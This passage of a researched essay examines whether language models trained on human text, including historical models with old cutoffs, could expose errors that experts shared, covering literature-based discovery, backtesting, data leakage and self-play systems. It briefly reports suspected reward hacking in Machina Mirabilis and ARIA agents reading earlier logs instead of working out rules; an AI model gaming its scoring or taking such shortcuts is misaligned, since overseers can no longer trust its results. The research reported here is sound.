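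Abreu and colleagues accept that real people's misconceptions rarely scatter like this, since non-experts tend to share them. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. If 90 people repeat a myth once each and ten specialists refute it twenty times each, the text contains 200 refutations and 90 repetitions, although nine people in ten believe the myth. In a second experiment, each simulated author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough authors who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model got nearly everything right. The simulated mistakes again seem to have been random, so the experiment tested whether a model can pick up specialist knowledge, but not whether it can do so when most non-specialists repeat the same error.

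This may partly explain why recent models reject most popular myths about psychology, a subject on which psychologists write a great deal. It does not help when the specialists share the error. The people who wrote most about ulcers blamed acid, so a model that gave their pages extra weight would have become more confident that acid was the cause.

Developers often apply the same idea to trained models' answers, asking one model many times or several models once and taking the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, including many where the majority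 was wrong, although with so many models some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses.

Human text sometimes contains no evidence against what its authors believe. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) used three openly available models and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Programs run to check the answer corrected more errors than they introduced, but such a program adds information that the pooled answers did not contain.

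### Joining facts that nobody has read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between the papers of two groups of medical researchers who were unaware of each other's work. One group had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump, and affects how blood vessels tighten. The other group studied Raynaud's disease, in which small arteries in the fingers close in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. They had reported that patients tend to have more viscous blood and platelets that clump more easily. Together, the findings implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed.

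*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general pattern, in which one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no article belongs to both, so nobody has asked whether A and C are connected. Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for what such literatures imply together. He later found other examples, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

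Doctors soon tested the idea about fish oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers put the patients' hands in cold water and timed how long an attack took to start. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil had no attack when tested at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

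Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took a preliminary report of this trial as support for his method. The report reasonably supports the claim about fish oil, though it covers very few patients. It is weaker support for the method, because we can't tell from one success how often the method would fail on other pairs of literatures.

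Later attempts to automate the search suggest that there are a great many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank everything that shared connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections, and 1,512th on a statistical measure of their strength. Magnesium ranked higher on the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* trained a program to discard uninformative connections and filtered the candidates by type. Using only medical records from before 1986, it moved fish oil up to 45th. The researchers already knew which answer they wanted near the top, and even so, someone working down the list would have had 44 other ideas to consider first. Swanson did much of the selecting by his own judgement, rather than starting with a ranked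 list of everything.

Language models can pick up connections of this kind without anyone specifying A, B or C. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple model on millions of materials science abstracts. The model assigned each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Some materials had lists similar to the one for "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity), although no abstract had described them that way. When the researchers trained the model only on older abstracts, the materials it ranked as most similar to "thermoelectric" were much more likely than others to appear in later studies of thermoelectrics.

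That result is impressive, but it raises a difficulty for anyone looking for shared errors. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, argue that such models succeed by predicting what scientists will think of next. If researchers study a material three years later, they were going to find it anyway. Sourati and Evans therefore built a model that also takes account of who the scientists are, and used it to search where they were unlikely to look. Extending Swanson's reasoning, they argue that a link between two separate subjects will probably go unmade if nobody has a viewpoint that covers both. They call the model's hypotheses "alien" and report that these show no less scientific promise than ordinary ones. The later version, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), claims that such hypotheses outperform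 published discoveries. They still need to be tested by experiment. Scientists are unlikely to test ideas they are unlikely to have, so checking these predictions against later papers is harder than checking Tshitoyan's.

A large language model could also combine evidence during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance and direction between Paris, labelled "City 50337", and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements never named Paris or included any other information about it. When asked afterwards what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, the model gave answers that fit Paris far more often than a baseline would. In another task, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

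The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both tasks this way, so it had probably worked out the city during training rather than by recalling a few statements when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but *Connecting the Dots* describes the ability as unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures.

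A shared error in a real literature would be harder to discover. The researchers supplied thousands of statements about City 50337, and apart from some deliberate noise in the distances, all of them pointed to the same place. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to match the new name to it. Evidence against a shared medical belief might appear in five papers out of ten thousand, most of which assume the belief is true, and it might point to something that has no name yet.

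Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could join facts in their fictional world. They asked questions that required facts from two specialist authors, such as where a person's employer has its headquarters, when one author knew the employer and the other knew the headquarters. A small model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60%. This helps explain why models that reason in writing can get more from the same text. But for simplicity, the researchers gave these authors no false beliefs. Neither this study nor *Connecting the Dots* planted an error that every author shared and then checked whether the joined facts could overturn it.

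Joining facts can clearly uncover something everyone has missed, as it did with fish oil for Raynaud's. It can also expose a false belief everyone shares, if the joined facts are incompatible with that belief. For example, a reader who compared the 1940 report on silver stains with Palmer's search for stomach bacteria could have seen that the search proved little. That would have removed a reason for thinking the stomach was sterile, though it wouldn't have shown what causes ulcers.

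### Finding contradictions

Swanson's two literatures agreed with each other, but published results can also conflict. In that case, either at least one result is wrong or there is a hidden difference between the studies, which gives the reader a particular place to look. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether questions built from such conflicts lead to claims that later turn out to be false.

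Mao, an independent researcher, borrowed the idea of backtesting from finance, where traders test a strategy on old prices. A system generates research questions from papers published before a cutoff date, 31 December 2020 in the main study, and records which papers each question came from. The experimenter then freezes the questions so that nobody can reword them after seeing what happened. For each question, a program searches for evidence in a separate collection of papers from 2021 to 2026. It selects the eight papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to the question, and a language model acting as judge reads them.

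The judge gives each question two labels. The first records whether later work answered the question, made progress on it, raised it again without settling it, or did not address it. The second records what happened to the question's premise, the claim it rests on. Mao counts a refuted premise as a success because the question pointed to a published conclusion that turned out to be wrong.

A pilot used ten questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. One concerned HD 209458 b, for which an influential 2017 analysis had reported much less water vapour than astronomers would expect from a gas with the Sun's composition. The question was whether the atmosphere really had so little water or the result was an artefact of the analysis's assumptions. By 2025, three independent analyses had found an amount of water consistent with the Sun's composition, so the original result was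 an artefact.

This is close to what the search for shared errors needs, but people had helped. The system's original question assumed that the water level was low. The people who edited the questions before freezing them knew the literature published after 2020, and they changed this one to ask whether the low level was real. Mao published a log of the edits and argues that this edit did not give away the answer, but accepts that the refutation could count only because of the new wording.

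A larger study used several automatic methods to produce questions, with 125 questions for each method. For two of them, a simple program without a language model searched for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, such as one reporting a molecule in a planet's atmosphere and another reporting none. Either OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or a fixed template then turned each pair into a question. For comparison, Mao showed GPT-4.1 a sample of abstracts and asked it for the most valuable open questions. Two other methods used a template to ask whether the result of a randomly chosen paper or a highly cited one would hold up.

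| How the questions were made | Later work took up the question | Later work answered it | Later work refuted its premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting pairs, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Conflicting pairs, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Highly cited papers, worded by a template | 87% | 26% | 3.2% |
| Random papers, worded by a template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

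When asked directly, GPT-4.1 produced broad questions about popular topics. It did far better when a program first showed it where two papers disagreed. Of the questions it worded from these conflicting pairs, 95% named a particular planet or other object, compared with only 5% of those it produced when asked directly. Researchers later worked on nearly all the broad questions, but none rested on a claim that later work overturned. If this holds more widely, a model may have been trained on evidence against a belief and still not mention it in answer to an open question. Mao used one style of prompt and one family of models, though, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of 2026.

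GPT-4.1's training data ran to June 2024, so it probably covered many of the refutations. The frozen cutoff can't prevent this leakage, because the later knowledge is inside the model. Mao tested for it by repeating the study with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. For the 2024 cutoff, the papers that decided the outcome came out in 2025 and 2026, after the model's training data ended. Later work refuted the premises of 5 of the 50 questions that GPT-4.1 worded from conflicting pairs at that cutoff, about the same rate as before. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, although the training data may have included early 2024 papers with hints of how some conflicts would end.

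Mao concludes that the ability to anticipate later science comes mainly from the structure of the evidence, and that the language model supplies clear wording. The results only partly support this. The template method could not leak anything because it contained no language model, but it found few refuted premises in the main study and none among 198 questions in the study of four cutoffs. In the latter study, later work answered about 9% of the template method's questions, compared with about 15% of those GPT-4.1 produced when asked directly. The method that consistently did well combined conflicting pairs with a language model. The model may contribute only clear wording, as Mao believes, or it may also use its knowledge of astronomy to guess which side of a conflict looks weak.

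The labels are not very reliable. A professional annotation team and an author of the system behind the ten pilot questions independently labelled 90 of the results. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two leading language models agreed more closely with each other, at 0.60, but neither agreed well with either human rater. When Mao gave the judge papers from a different question, it still labelled the original question as taken up by later work in 20% of cases. One alternative judge labelled no premises refuted, so under that judge the difference between 13% and 0% disappears. No judge reversed the order of the methods, and Mao recommends relying on the comparisons rather than the percentages.

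These results are also limited as evidence about collective blind spots because the program looked for pairs of abstracts that took opposite sides, so in each case somebody had already published the other view. Some pairs will have been open disputes among astronomers. Others may have been conflicts that nobody had noticed, which would count as traces, but the 13% figure includes both. Mao proposes a measure that could separate them, the number of years between a system's question and the first time scientists ask it themselves, but reports no values because nobody has collected the dates. This is also a single study, by one author, of one field, in which astronomers happened to start settling old arguments with a new space telescope partway through the period.

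A cleaner test is under way. On 17 August 2026, Mao fixed a set of 200 new questions produced by four automatic methods. They will be scored in 2031 against papers published from 2027 to 2030, so no model used to produce the questions can have had access to those papers.

### What has to be in the text

Joining facts and finding contradictions can both help expose a shared error, but only if someone has recorded evidence of it. That person does not have to understand what the evidence shows. The doctors who thought stomach bacteria might be contaminants still reported how many patients had them, and a later reader could use that number without accepting their explanation.

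Some errors leave much less evidence in the text. If nobody looks in the right place, or no instrument can detect the effect, the papers contain no evidence either way. Evidence can also exist but never reach the text, because researchers discard odd results as failed experiments and journals reject papers that contradict what reviewers believe. Even a model trained on everything humans have published learns only from what authors and editors chose to keep, and they made those choices while holding the shared belief.

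Even when human text contains no evidence against a shared belief, it may show that nobody has looked for any. A reader of enough methods sections can notice that every laboratory used the same stain, or threw out its culture plates after two days. That is a reason to doubt a negative result and to propose incubating the plates for longer, but the text does not show whether anything would then grow.

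Traces can also be too faint to pick out, because most observations in a large literature that conflict with an accepted belief come from contaminated samples, misread instruments or chance. Swanson's link was in print, but a program ranked a thousand others above it. Of the 125 questions that GPT-4.1 worded from conflicting pairs, about 16 led to a refuted premise. That rate is good for choosing what to study next, but too low for deciding what to believe. How many real traces a model can pick out depends on what was in print at the time, so the natural test is to train one on text from a period whose errors we now know.

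## What have models trained only on text from the past been able to discover?

A historical language model, or vintage model, is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so it has not read the later corrections of its period's errors. Such models are the most direct test of whether text alone can reveal a shared error, because we can check their claims against those corrections. If a current model named an error that everyone shares today, we would have no accepted source to check it against.

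In 1900, most physicists believed that light travelled through the ether, a substance thought to fill all of space. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through it in 1887 and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to cancel the expected signal. The training data for a model trained on everything up to 1900 would have included the 1887 result and the attempts to reconcile it with the ether, but not Einstein's 1905 paper, which did without the ether.

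Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a pessimistic prediction about such models by the writer Adam Mastroianni. He imagines an AI in ancient Greece that has learned all human knowledge and is asked how to land on the moon. It replies that nobody can, because the moon is a god. A real model of that period would also have had other views in its training text, since Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon is made of earth.

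In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of general intelligence, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*. According to the article, the historical models built so far are a long way from that kind of breakthrough.

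The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. The training text would therefore already contain the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not have had, and most of the remaining work would be mathematical. Physicists in 1911 could also see that Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, so the test is closer to solving an open problem than to discovering an error that nobody had noticed.

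The Einstein Test is a more formal proposal. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers, and gives the system only what people knew before that breakthrough. The experts then pose the problems scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The system passes if its solution is equivalent to the historical one or better.

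The Einstein Test also lets the system ask for experiments. The experts give it any result that the equipment of the period could have produced, and if that equipment was inadequate, the system can design its own approach. Passing with the help of experiments would not show that text alone is enough. Running the test both with and without experiments would show how much the experiments contribute.

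### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, hoping it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

Hla's prompts helped the model a great deal. They pointed out which assumptions to question and described the relevant observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, Hla supplied a version of Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating box.

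Before Hla trained the model to follow instructions, it tended to use classical concepts, as one would expect from a model that had learned to predict the writing of nineteenth-century physicists. Some of its answers were promising. Asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which 张 considers close to the idea of light quanta. But most of its answers sounded like physics of the period and did not explain the observation.

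The answer about pulses is less impressive because George Stokes had already argued in the 1890s that X-rays, discovered in 1895, were a succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model trained on text up to 1900 may simply have applied his description to ordinary light. The important part of Einstein's 1905 proposal was that each quantum carries an amount of energy fixed by the light's frequency. This explained why brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make each one faster, neither of which is explained by pulses alone.

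In 1902, after the model's cutoff, Philipp Lenard published the measurement showing that brighter light does not make the electrons faster. A model can't fairly be expected to explain a result it has never read, so a prompt has to supply it. But Hla also did much of the work of noticing which results mattered. A physicist in 1900 had a long list of odd results and no way to know which would bring down a theory, while Hla knew and asked about those. The general relativity prompt also supplied much of the proposal, since the accelerating box leads almost directly to the equivalence principle.

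Hla suspects that some of the successes may come from reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever its scoring rule favours without solving the problem. The model's instruction training may also have helped. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hla's model, there called GPT-1900, learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Those answers could have contained modern ideas about physics even if they never mentioned quanta.

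A model that gives enough answers will sometimes, by chance, say something that a modern reader recognises as a later idea. To judge whether the remark about pulses was more than luck, one would have to count the model's equally fluent wrong proposals. Ideally, the grader would not know which theory was later accepted, but almost any physicist qualified to grade the answers would know.

### What talkie can predict

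In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a much larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

The researchers who built talkie want to find out whether models trained only on text from the past can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on photocopying. They have not reported results for these. Their first experiments measured something easier, which is how improbable talkie rates descriptions of events that happened after its training text ends.

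Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated how improbable each was according to talkie. The measure adds up the training penalty, −log *p*, over the whole description and divides by its length:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / number of bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. For a 100-byte sentence, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte means the model assigns the sentence a probability about a million times lower. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

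This measure is useful for checking that a model's knowledge declines after its cutoff, but it is little help in judging whether the model can discover things. A description of an event in 1960 can be surprising because nobody could have foreseen the event, or because it contains a name that did not exist in 1930. The measure is also an imperfect check on the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) compares a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 to other models trained on old texts. Relative to a modern model, the other models' surprise also rose by at least 9% for events after 1840, even though one of them had been trained on a collection that included the history the test events came from.

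Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn to program, which nobody could have learned from text published before 1931. They put several short Python functions in the prompt, asked for a new one, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but improved slowly and steadily as they got larger.

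Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. If so, talkie can apply an old idea in a setting its training text never described. But the examples showed it what a program looks like, and a test suite was used to identify which of the 100 attempts worked.

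When asked for forecasts, talkie mostly repeats the expectations of the past. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model predicted a billion inhabitants for Europe in 2026, and steamships that would cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the answer sounds decades older than the cutoff. This is a problem for any test of discovery, because a cutoff does not ensure that a model uses the latest knowledge in its training text, and the newest science will be a small part of a collection covering many decades.

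Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely, on the grounds that the madness of the first had passed, though its answer included a warning about tensions between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. The answer is a reasonable summary of what hopeful people wrote in the 1920s.

Historical models seem to inherit moral views in the same way. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people predict how either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, those who had predicted talkie's judgments held less strongly to the common belief that people used to be more moral. This is what one would expect if talkie's output reflects the moral attitudes of its period, but the experiment did not test whether it could generate objections to them.

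### How later knowledge gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed parts of his New Deal. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, a war it had called unlikely. An apparent discovery can be worthless if later text has leaked into the training data in this way.

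Collections of old text often contain newer text by mistake. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to later editions, libraries stamp and catalogue their copies, and catalogues give wrong dates. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found 13 scans from a library's modern lending collections in a body of Polish text that was supposed to end in 1918. Checking the catalogue's date field had caught none of them. Searching the text for modern words or dates helps, but it also flags text that really is old. A software error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because it described a sixty-year loan.

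Luo and colleagues found a subtler source of post-cutoff text when they built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff at the end of 1913. Their main collection sometimes listed volumes of journals and other series under the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. They traced the model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to one such volume.

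To measure leakage, researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They counted an answer as correct if it gave accurate information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff it knew about | Events after the cutoff it knew about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
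| Machina Mirabilis (GPT-1900) | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models at the bottom look the least contaminated by modern text, but they could recall so little of their training data that any leakage would be unlikely to show in their output. TimeCapsuleLLM also produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", so its training data included some modern text. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as historical models grow.

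Even talkie's 0.9% is only about nine events. That is low enough for many historical uses, but a test of discovery depends on one particular idea. A single misdated lecture on relativity could spoil Hassabis's test, and a list of well-known historical events probably wouldn't reveal it. Testers would have to search the training text for the discovery itself, including descriptions that use none of its later vocabulary.

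Using modern models in the final stages of training can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues built their first instruction examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers, and finished by training it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. TypewriterLM's example answers were restricted more tightly, to words from an old source passage and a short list of common grammatical words, but a modern model still helped write and select the questions.

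### What a failure would show

If a leak-free model clearly succeeded, that would refute the claim that text is not enough, at least for that discovery. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because today's historical models have weaknesses unrelated to their training cutoffs.

These models learn from text with many transcription errors, because nobody published digitally in 1930 and software has to convert scanned pages into text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on this kind of text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on modern AI models reads scans more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

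Cleaning can also remove evidence a model would need to make a discovery. Kocur's cleaning of the Polish scans dropped lines in which too few of the words consisted of letters. Those lines contained 52% of the digits in the text, so the cleaning thinned out tables and price lists. If the evidence against a shared belief is in a table of measurements, a filter like this may delete it before training starts. Of the passages Kocur sampled to correct by hand, 45% were too damaged to correct.

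The choice of documents also matters. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society scientific papers. Talkie's training data includes more journals but is mainly in English. Einstein, Planck and many of the physicists they were answering published in German, so an English model with a 1911 cutoff would be trained on much less of the debate than Einstein had read. Ranke-4B is a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, mainly to aid historical research. Its cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946, so asking every model in the family the same questions could show whether an answer appears only once the discovery is in print.

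None of these models is close to the size of a leading modern one. Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Beyond that, the fixed supply of text from before 1931 limits further growth, and an earlier cutoff leaves even less text.

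Some failures may also come from how researchers ask questions. Under a stricter standard that required the right year, talkie correctly answered 2.9% of Luo's questions about events before its cutoff when it had been trained only to predict text, and 34.5% after instruction training. The instruction training more likely taught the model how to answer questions than the history itself.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on 866 questions drawn from texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie did better than any of the modern models tested when scored on how much probability it gave to the authentic answer and to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. But when models had to write their own answers, historical models could not compete with commercial ones. A model may therefore give a correct idea more probability than the alternatives and still be unable to state it.

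This suggests an easier test than asking the model for a theory. Researchers could write several explanations of an old puzzle in the language of the period, only one of them correct, and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. They could test talkie on continental drift, which most geologists rejected in 1930 although Wegener had published evidence for it from matching fossils and rocks. A high probability would not show that the model could have proposed the theory itself, and it might only reflect Wegener's writing in the training data. A low probability would suggest that the model had learned the majority view from the text it was trained on.

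A control model would help with the problem of size. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but on modern web text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half the overall gap. If the twin, whose training text covers relativity, could not follow the argument from the accelerating box either, we would learn nothing about the effect of old text from talkie's failure. The comparison is still imperfect because the twin's text is cleaner and covers different subjects.

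Better data and larger models might not be enough. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to test whether it would find the law of gravity. As 张 reports, it produced a different, wrong law for each system, even though the data were clean and leakage was not an issue. The parallel with human text is loose, since physicists' writing includes their reasoning and orbital data contain none, but the result shows that a model can learn a great deal from its data without finding the simple rule behind them.

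### Disguising a known discovery

Researchers can avoid small models and bad scans by testing a modern model, but its training data already contains the answer. Yakura and colleagues note that telling the model to reason as if it were 1900 doesn't reliably exclude later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark scientific results as conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology, then ask a model to reconstruct the solution. The rewording should distinguish models that can derive the idea from those that have only memorised the standard wording.

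However, disguising a discovery as a puzzle does little to stop a model from using what people learned from that discovery. Suppose a puzzle describes a container whose lining keeps developing holes, a corrosive liquid that everyone blames, and small living things that most inspectors cannot see. A modern model could solve it by recognising ulcers, or by applying the general lesson, learned partly from the ulcer case, that a hidden organism may cause a disease long blamed on something else. Whoever writes the puzzle also chooses which facts to include, so the model doesn't have to find them among thousands of irrelevant ones, much as with Hla's prompts. AInstein may be a good test of whether a model can propose an explanation, but it cannot show that the model would have noticed the error.

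Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a discovery too recent for them to have learned about, to see whether they begin to ask the right questions. Like backtesting research questions against later papers, this test can use a full-strength modern model and needs no scans of old texts. But each discovery can be used only until developers train the next model, and few discoveries in any year overturn something that everyone believed.

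A third option is to invent a world with its own hidden laws, so that no human text can contain the answer. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried this with simulated worlds that AI agents investigate using tools. In early runs, ARIA (2026) found that when old logs were visible, agents sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so information can leak in an invented world too. An invented world also has no literature by sincere but mistaken experts, so it tests whether a model can find a rule, but not whether it can overcome a belief that its training text takes for granted.

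## Can a model expose a shared error by reasoning alone?

Unlike an invented world, Go and chess have a long literature by sincere experts who may all be wrong. Their results are also easier to check than those in medicine, because a short program can apply the rules and determine who won. Mathematics is similar, since a proof assistant can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises. A model working in these fields can learn that an unpopular idea is right without observing the physical world, so if reasoning alone can expose a shared error, it should be able to do so in these fields. Ethics is much harder because, although people have certainly shared moral errors, no experiment or program can show that a practice is wrong.

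### How a model learns from a checker

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learns board games by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Its neural network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses these probabilities and estimates to explore promising lines of play, and usually picks a better move than the network would have picked alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules determine the winner. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

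According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random moves, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. Its training uses no human opinion, so AlphaZero becomes more likely to play a move that wins, even if every master dislikes it. The learning is narrow, though. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

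AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton use as their main example, applies the same cycle to mathematics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe training a network first to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in the proof assistant Lean. Mathematics has no opening position to start from, so they also needed a supply of problems, and they used a language model to translate about a million into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the original problem, but AlphaProof could still train by trying to prove or disprove them.

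At each step, AlphaProof suggests a command that transforms what remains to be proved, and Lean either carries it out or rejects it. AlphaProof loses one point per step, which favours short proofs. For each statement, a program randomly assigns AlphaProof to try to prove it or disprove it. The random assignment matters for shared errors because human mathematicians put most of their effort into whichever answer they expect to be true.

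At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. A language model's proposals can therefore be useful even if most are false, provided that something reliable can reject the bad ones. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts. Its results don't show that it can correct an error that mathematicians share.

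### What self-play showed about human habits

Go players had more to unlearn. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned first from human games and then from self-play. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, its move 37 astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the probability of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. The chess models trained only to predict human moves could outperform the players they learned from only by favouring the most popular move. AlphaGo could choose a move it predicted a human would almost never play, because self-play had given it separate evidence about which moves win.

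DeepMind's (2017) review of AlphaGo's innovations describes a clearer case of a mistaken belief. Players had long thought it was wrong to invade a corner early in the game at the "3-3 point", three lines in from each edge. The invasion takes the corner, but the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early but left out some of the textbook exchanges, so it kept most of the gain while giving the opponent less influence. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, on the Go website 361points, calls the missed invasion the biggest blind spot in human Go.

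After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version 89–11 a few months later.

People also played better once they could study with such programs. *Computers and chess masters* reviews research showing that the quality of moves in Go was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. The program was probably the cause, because Korean players who had no access to it during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. However, these studies generally use a strong Go program to grade the moves, so they would miss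 any error that people had copied from the program.

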